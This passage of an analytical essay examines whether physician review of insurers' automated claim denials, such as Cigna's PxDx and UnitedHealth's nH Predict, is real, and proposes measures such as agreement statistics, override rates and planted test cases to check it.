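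Published data can't test this account. Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%* cites a KFF analysis, which found that the prior-authorization figures insurers release combine all services and that insurers need not report their reasons for denials. A better test would compare one insurer's insured and self-funded plans in the same state, measuring how many denials clinicians decided and how long they spent on them. Insurers probably hold most of those records. State regulators could ask for the records on insured plans, but they would need the Labor Department or the employers to obtain those on self-funded plans.

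## Testing whether the human review is real

Most laws on denials specify who must review a case, but few give anyone a way to check that the review happened. The public knows about reviewers' work mainly from leaked documents, lawsuits and one Senate inquiry. The three best-known cases have produced one settlement and two lawsuits still far from trial, so courts have established very little about what the reviewers did.

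### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. A simple program that doesn't require AI pays claims that match the list and sends mismatches to one of Cigna's medical directors, who signs the denial.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, roughly 3,000 per working day. These figures come from internal Cigna records. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

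The records also suggest why Cigna denied claims in bulk. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for all of these tests without review, and estimated that the change would let it deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Careful review of claims this small would have cost more than it saved, so Cigna's realistic choices were to pay them or deny them in bulk.

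Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna also called the lawsuit that followed "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides, Cigna's lawyers dispute the 1.2-second figure. They write that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial.

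The two accounts agree that software selects the claims and a doctor signs the denials. Cigna's list of what the doctor reviewed does not mention the patient's medical records. The remaining dispute is whether checking a code against a policy counts as a doctor's decision on medical necessity.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the lawsuit's claims for unpaid benefits but let it proceed on claims that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA and engaged in unfair competition under California law (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The unfair competition claim relies on California's older rule that only a clinician may deny care as unnecessary, so it could become the first real test of whether a bulk signature satisfies such a rule.

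That test now depends on two plaintiffs. A third left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and only one of the remaining two, Samantha Dababneh, still has a claim under California law. The parties then proposed, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider class and that Cigna answer by 11 January 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may eventually show how long its doctors spent reviewing claims.

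### nH Predict and the 90% figure

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a Medicare Advantage patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, regardless of the patient's condition.

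The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry.

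The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from a lawsuit. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove, that over 90% of patients' claim denials are reversed on appeal. Even if this is true, it covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Calculating the tool's error rate would require a count of wrong denials among all the cases it influenced, and nobody has published one.

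The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their footnote cites a KFF report on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of coverage. In Medicare Advantage, the share is around 12%. If both of the plaintiffs' figures were right, appeals would have reversed fewer than two denials per thousand, which would not prove that the tool is accurate or that it is wrong nine times out of ten.

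The more important allegation for judging the human review is that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who didn't. The plaintiffs cite reporting by the health news site STAT for this. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. A target for the average across many patients would leave more room in individual cases but still push staff towards the prediction.

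UnitedHealth has said that it uses nH Predict only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. It denies using the tool for coverage determinations, Scripps News reported. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to disclose internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

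Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs must ask for class status by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

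### The Senate's inquiry into post-acute care

The majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also examined post-acute care in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Using documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna, they found that all three insurers denied requests for this care far more often than other requests. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review.

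The denial rates come from the insurers' own data, so they are better evidence than a plaintiff's allegation, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the surge. According to the insurance broker NFP, the report found that AI-based software contributed to it. The timing fits, but a plan could also double its denials by telling its clinicians to be stricter. The rates alone can't show how many of the extra denials were wrong, or whether a clinician read each file before signing the denial.

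### The Labor Department's case against UMR

In July 2023, the US Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles claims for self-funded employer plans, over bulk denials. The suit, brought on behalf of people in at least 2,136 plans, alleged that UMR decided emergency-room claims from diagnosis codes alone. Under the law, coverage depends on whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought the symptoms were an emergency, so a patient with chest pain is covered even if the diagnosis turns out to be heartburn.

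The department also alleged that UMR denied all claims for urine drug tests from 2015 to 2018. According to Healthcare Dive, UMR changed this only after finding that appeals had reversed 98% of its denials for tests ordered in emergency rooms. It then allegedly kept denying every test ordered outside an emergency room or urgent care centre. UnitedHealthcare replied that the complaint dealt with processes it no longer used.

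UMR settled in February 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2025) requires it to pay or arrange payment of at least $20.25 million. Patients receive $68.85 for each drug test that UMR refused to cover, or up to $172.12 if they can prove they paid more. UMR must also reprocess emergency claims for its current clients.

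The order lets UMR charge most of this money to the employers whose plans it runs. That is somewhat reasonable, since the plans would have paid the claims if UMR had approved them. But UMR, which was responsible for the process, mainly pays only the administrative costs and a penalty equal to 10% of the drug-test payments. UMR also agreed to stop using the two policies unless the law changes. The order does not require a clinician to review future claims.

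KFF points out that the case did not necessarily involve AI. The alleged process, like PxDx, needed only a list of codes. A regulator who looks for rubber-stamping only where a company reports using AI will therefore miss some of the worst cases.

### Experiments on people who check software

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Most of the best evidence for it comes from studies of clinicians making diagnoses. Their task resembles claims review because a trained person reads a file alongside a recommendation that may be wrong.

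In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 85% and the second 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors caused the whole gap, they lowered scores on those three cases by about 28 points.

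Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group dropped from 82% to 46%.

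Showing people how the software reached its answer may not help either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered that by 11 points. With images highlighting what had influenced the model's answer, accuracy was still 9 points lower than without help, even though the images sometimes showed that the model had relied on something irrelevant. A plan therefore can't assume that its physicians will spot a bad recommendation because the software displays its reasons.

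Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct estimate in 7% of cases. This rate was far lower than in the mammography study, perhaps because the experts had made their own estimates before they saw the advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

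Green and Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, some of whom decided on simulated government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made them less willing to accept risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Trained loan officers may react differently.

None of these experiments studied people who review coverage denials. The experiments could overstate the problem, because participants didn't face a licensing board or a lawsuit if they were careless. They could also understate it, because nobody gave the participants 3,000 files a day or a target for agreeing with the software.

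### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the loan experiment, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that most ask people to do something they can't do reliably. He also argued that the rules make flawed software easier to adopt, because officials can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. If that person misses one, they get the blame instead of the managers who bought the software.

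In insurance, the worry is that a health plan could buy software that wrongly recommends many denials and reassure its regulator by pointing to the physicians who sign them. Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the justification and evidence for public review before adopting the software.

People sometimes do catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare workers who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the workers followed those scores less often than the correct ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They also had information from the call and other records, which a physician who sees only a diagnosis code does not have.

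Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be in the process to correct errors, but also to take responsibility, slow the process down or treat the applicant with respect. A physician who rarely catches the software's mistakes could still be useful as someone a medical board can discipline. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to decide which role the person has and then equip the person for it. This answers part of Green's case, but it does little for a patient who needed the error corrected.

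Green was also writing about government agencies. The public never votes on a private insurer's software, so a regulator would have to act on its behalf, as in Oliva's proposal to validate coverage software before sale. Until such a system exists, dropping the requirement for a clinician would leave patients with less protection. But Green is right that oversight should be backed by evidence, and insurers could produce much of that evidence cheaply.

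### Time, agreement and appeals

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, and it is most useful for identifying reviews that can't have happened. An adult reads about four words a second, so a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can read only about five words. Longer times are less conclusive, because a reviewer may leave a file open while she answers email, and a simple case may need only a minute. An examiner learns more from the spread of times than from the average, because a team could spend 20 minutes on each of a few difficult files and sign the rest in bulk.

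One test is to have two physicians decide the same case without seeing each other's answers or the software's. How often they agree shows how much a decision depends on who makes it. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurer whose underwriters priced identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

High agreement can mislead when nearly all decisions go the same way. If two reviewers each uphold 90% of denials, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance alone (81% where both uphold and 1% where both overturn). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

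kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these reviewers agree on 85% of cases, kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They hardly agree on which denials to overturn. Even a high kappa would not show that they were right, since both may have learned the same misreading of a coverage rule.

Appeals bring in information from outside the plan. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, according to figures Potter cites. KFF's analysis of 2024 found similar results. Plans denied 4.1 million requests, 11.5% of those denials were appealed, and about 81% of the appealed denials were reversed.

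Appeals therefore reversed about one denial in ten. Nobody appealed 88% of the denials, so the figures don't show how many of those were wrong. About 10% of all denials were mistaken if every unappealed denial was right, and more than 80% were if unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

People tend to appeal their stronger cases, so appealed cases are not a random sample. But some strong cases are never appealed, because people who are very ill may not manage it and many others will pay a small bill rather than fight it. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reported that the chair of a House committee questioned those denials in 2023 by citing Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where members appealed about one in five prior-authorization denials and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. The comparison gave a reason to investigate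 but could not show how many PxDx denials were wrong.

Appeal results don't always show whether the first reviewer was right. A denial may be reversed because the doctor sent new records, and a wrong denial may be upheld. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, appealed its refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. If Cigna had counted only its internal appeals, the denial would have looked correct.

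### One override rate, two kinds of review

The override rate is the share of software recommendations that human reviewers change. Suppose a plan's software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewers override 5%. The rate shows that they changed 50 recommendations, but not how many of those 50 were wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials overridden, out of 100 | 45 | 5 |
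| Correct denials overridden, out of 900 | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 55 | 95 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 (expected) | 18 | 2 |

Team A is good at choosing what to override, since nine out of ten of its changes are right. Team B does exactly as well as someone who picks 50 files at random. A regulator who saw only the 5% override rate could not tell the teams apart.

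The rate does limit how many errors the reviewers could have caught. The software was wrong 100 times and the reviewers changed only 50 recommendations, so they caught at most half of the errors. Even Team A left 55 patients with a wrongful denial. But a plan can calculate this limit only if it has an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong, and many plans won't have one.

Appeal success rates don't distinguish the teams well. If 20% of wrongly denied patients appeal and win, while 0.5% of correctly denied patients appeal and lose, about 71% of appeals against Team A's denials would succeed, compared with about 82% for Team B. Both rates could suggest that most denials are wrong, although 94% of Team A's and 90% of Team B's are correct. A reversal rate of around 80%, like the one in Medicare Advantage, can therefore occur even when a much smaller share of all denials is wrong.

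The health plan can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. It takes old cases that a panel of physicians has agreed should be approved, attaches a recommendation to deny, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. If it plants 40, Team A should catch about 18 and Team B about two. Chance will shift these counts, but Team A will rarely catch fewer than 12 and Team B will rarely catch more than five.

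Five planted errors would be too few, because Team B would catch at least one about 23% of the time and Team A would catch at most one about 26% of the time. The plan should also include correct denials. A team that overturned half of all denials without reading them would catch about 20 of the 40 planted errors and look better than Team A. Including correct denials would show that the team had overturned about half of those too.

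Airports have long tested their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A health plan would need to ensure that no letter from a planted case reaches a patient and that the cases do not count towards anyone's workload statistics. The errors must also resemble the ones the software really makes, such as missing a page in a scanned fax. Reviewers will easily catch a recommendation to deny insulin to a diabetic, so the plan would learn nothing from planting one.

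The number of planted errors can affect how people perform. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If a plan includes many planted errors, its reviewers may become more alert than usual, and the test will then overstate how well they normally catch errors. Spreading the planted cases over several months reduces this problem.

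To estimate how many patients it is wrongly denying now, the plan needs independent physicians to decide a random sample of recently signed denials again, without seeing the first decision. Planted errors can't show this. In the example, a recheck of 200 denials would find about 12 mistakes by Team A and 20 by Team B. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small, so the recheck is a weaker test of the reviewers than planted errors are. But it also identifies wrongly denied patients whose cases the plan can reopen.

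A lender can also use repayment records to check the loans that its underwriters approved when the model advised refusal. It has no such records for the applicants they refused, so it should still test refusals with planted or repeated files.

### What an examiner should look for

An examiner doesn't have to wait for a plan to run these tests. Ordinary records can already show that a review is probably not real:

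- reviewers sign denials in batches, or within seconds of opening them
- access logs show that reviewers seldom open the patient's original records
- the written reasons repeat the software's wording in case after case
- one reviewer overrides 1% of recommendations and a colleague with similar cases overrides 15%
- the override rate stays the same after an update that makes the software noticeably worse
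- managers rank reviewers by speed, by denials or by how closely they follow the prediction

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A vendor's template can make honest reasons look alike, and an experienced physician may need less time than a new one. Several signs together, or any one along with poor results on planted errors, would be hard to explain innocently. The examiner should also ask what the plan did after it last found a problem. UMR allegedly learned that appeals were reversing 98% of one group of refusals, then fixed that group but kept refusing the rest.

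The right remedy depends on why the review failed. If reviewers never open the records, the plan can disable batch signing and require a note of the facts behind each denial. If they read the records but follow the software anyway, the plan can hide the software's recommendation until they have recorded their own view. This adds time to every case, so a plan might start with the services where reviewers catch the smallest share of its planted test cases. If reviewers disagree with the software but feel unable to overrule it, training won't help, and the plan has to change its targets or its managers.

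Some software makes too many errors for any reviewer to correct. A plan that finds its software is this unreliable should stop using it to recommend denials, as Green wants, and should reopen the cases the software has already affected. Reopening only the appealed cases would leave out most of the people harmed. The UMR settlement is a better model because it requires UMR to reprocess emergency claims for its current clients' members whether or not they appealed.

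For small claims, proper review may cost more than the care. The plan can then ask the doctor's office to correct a mismatched code, or it can pay the claim, as Cigna did for the nerve test before 2014. The plan has a weak case for making a patient spend months appealing a denial if the denial isn't worth ten minutes of a physician's time.
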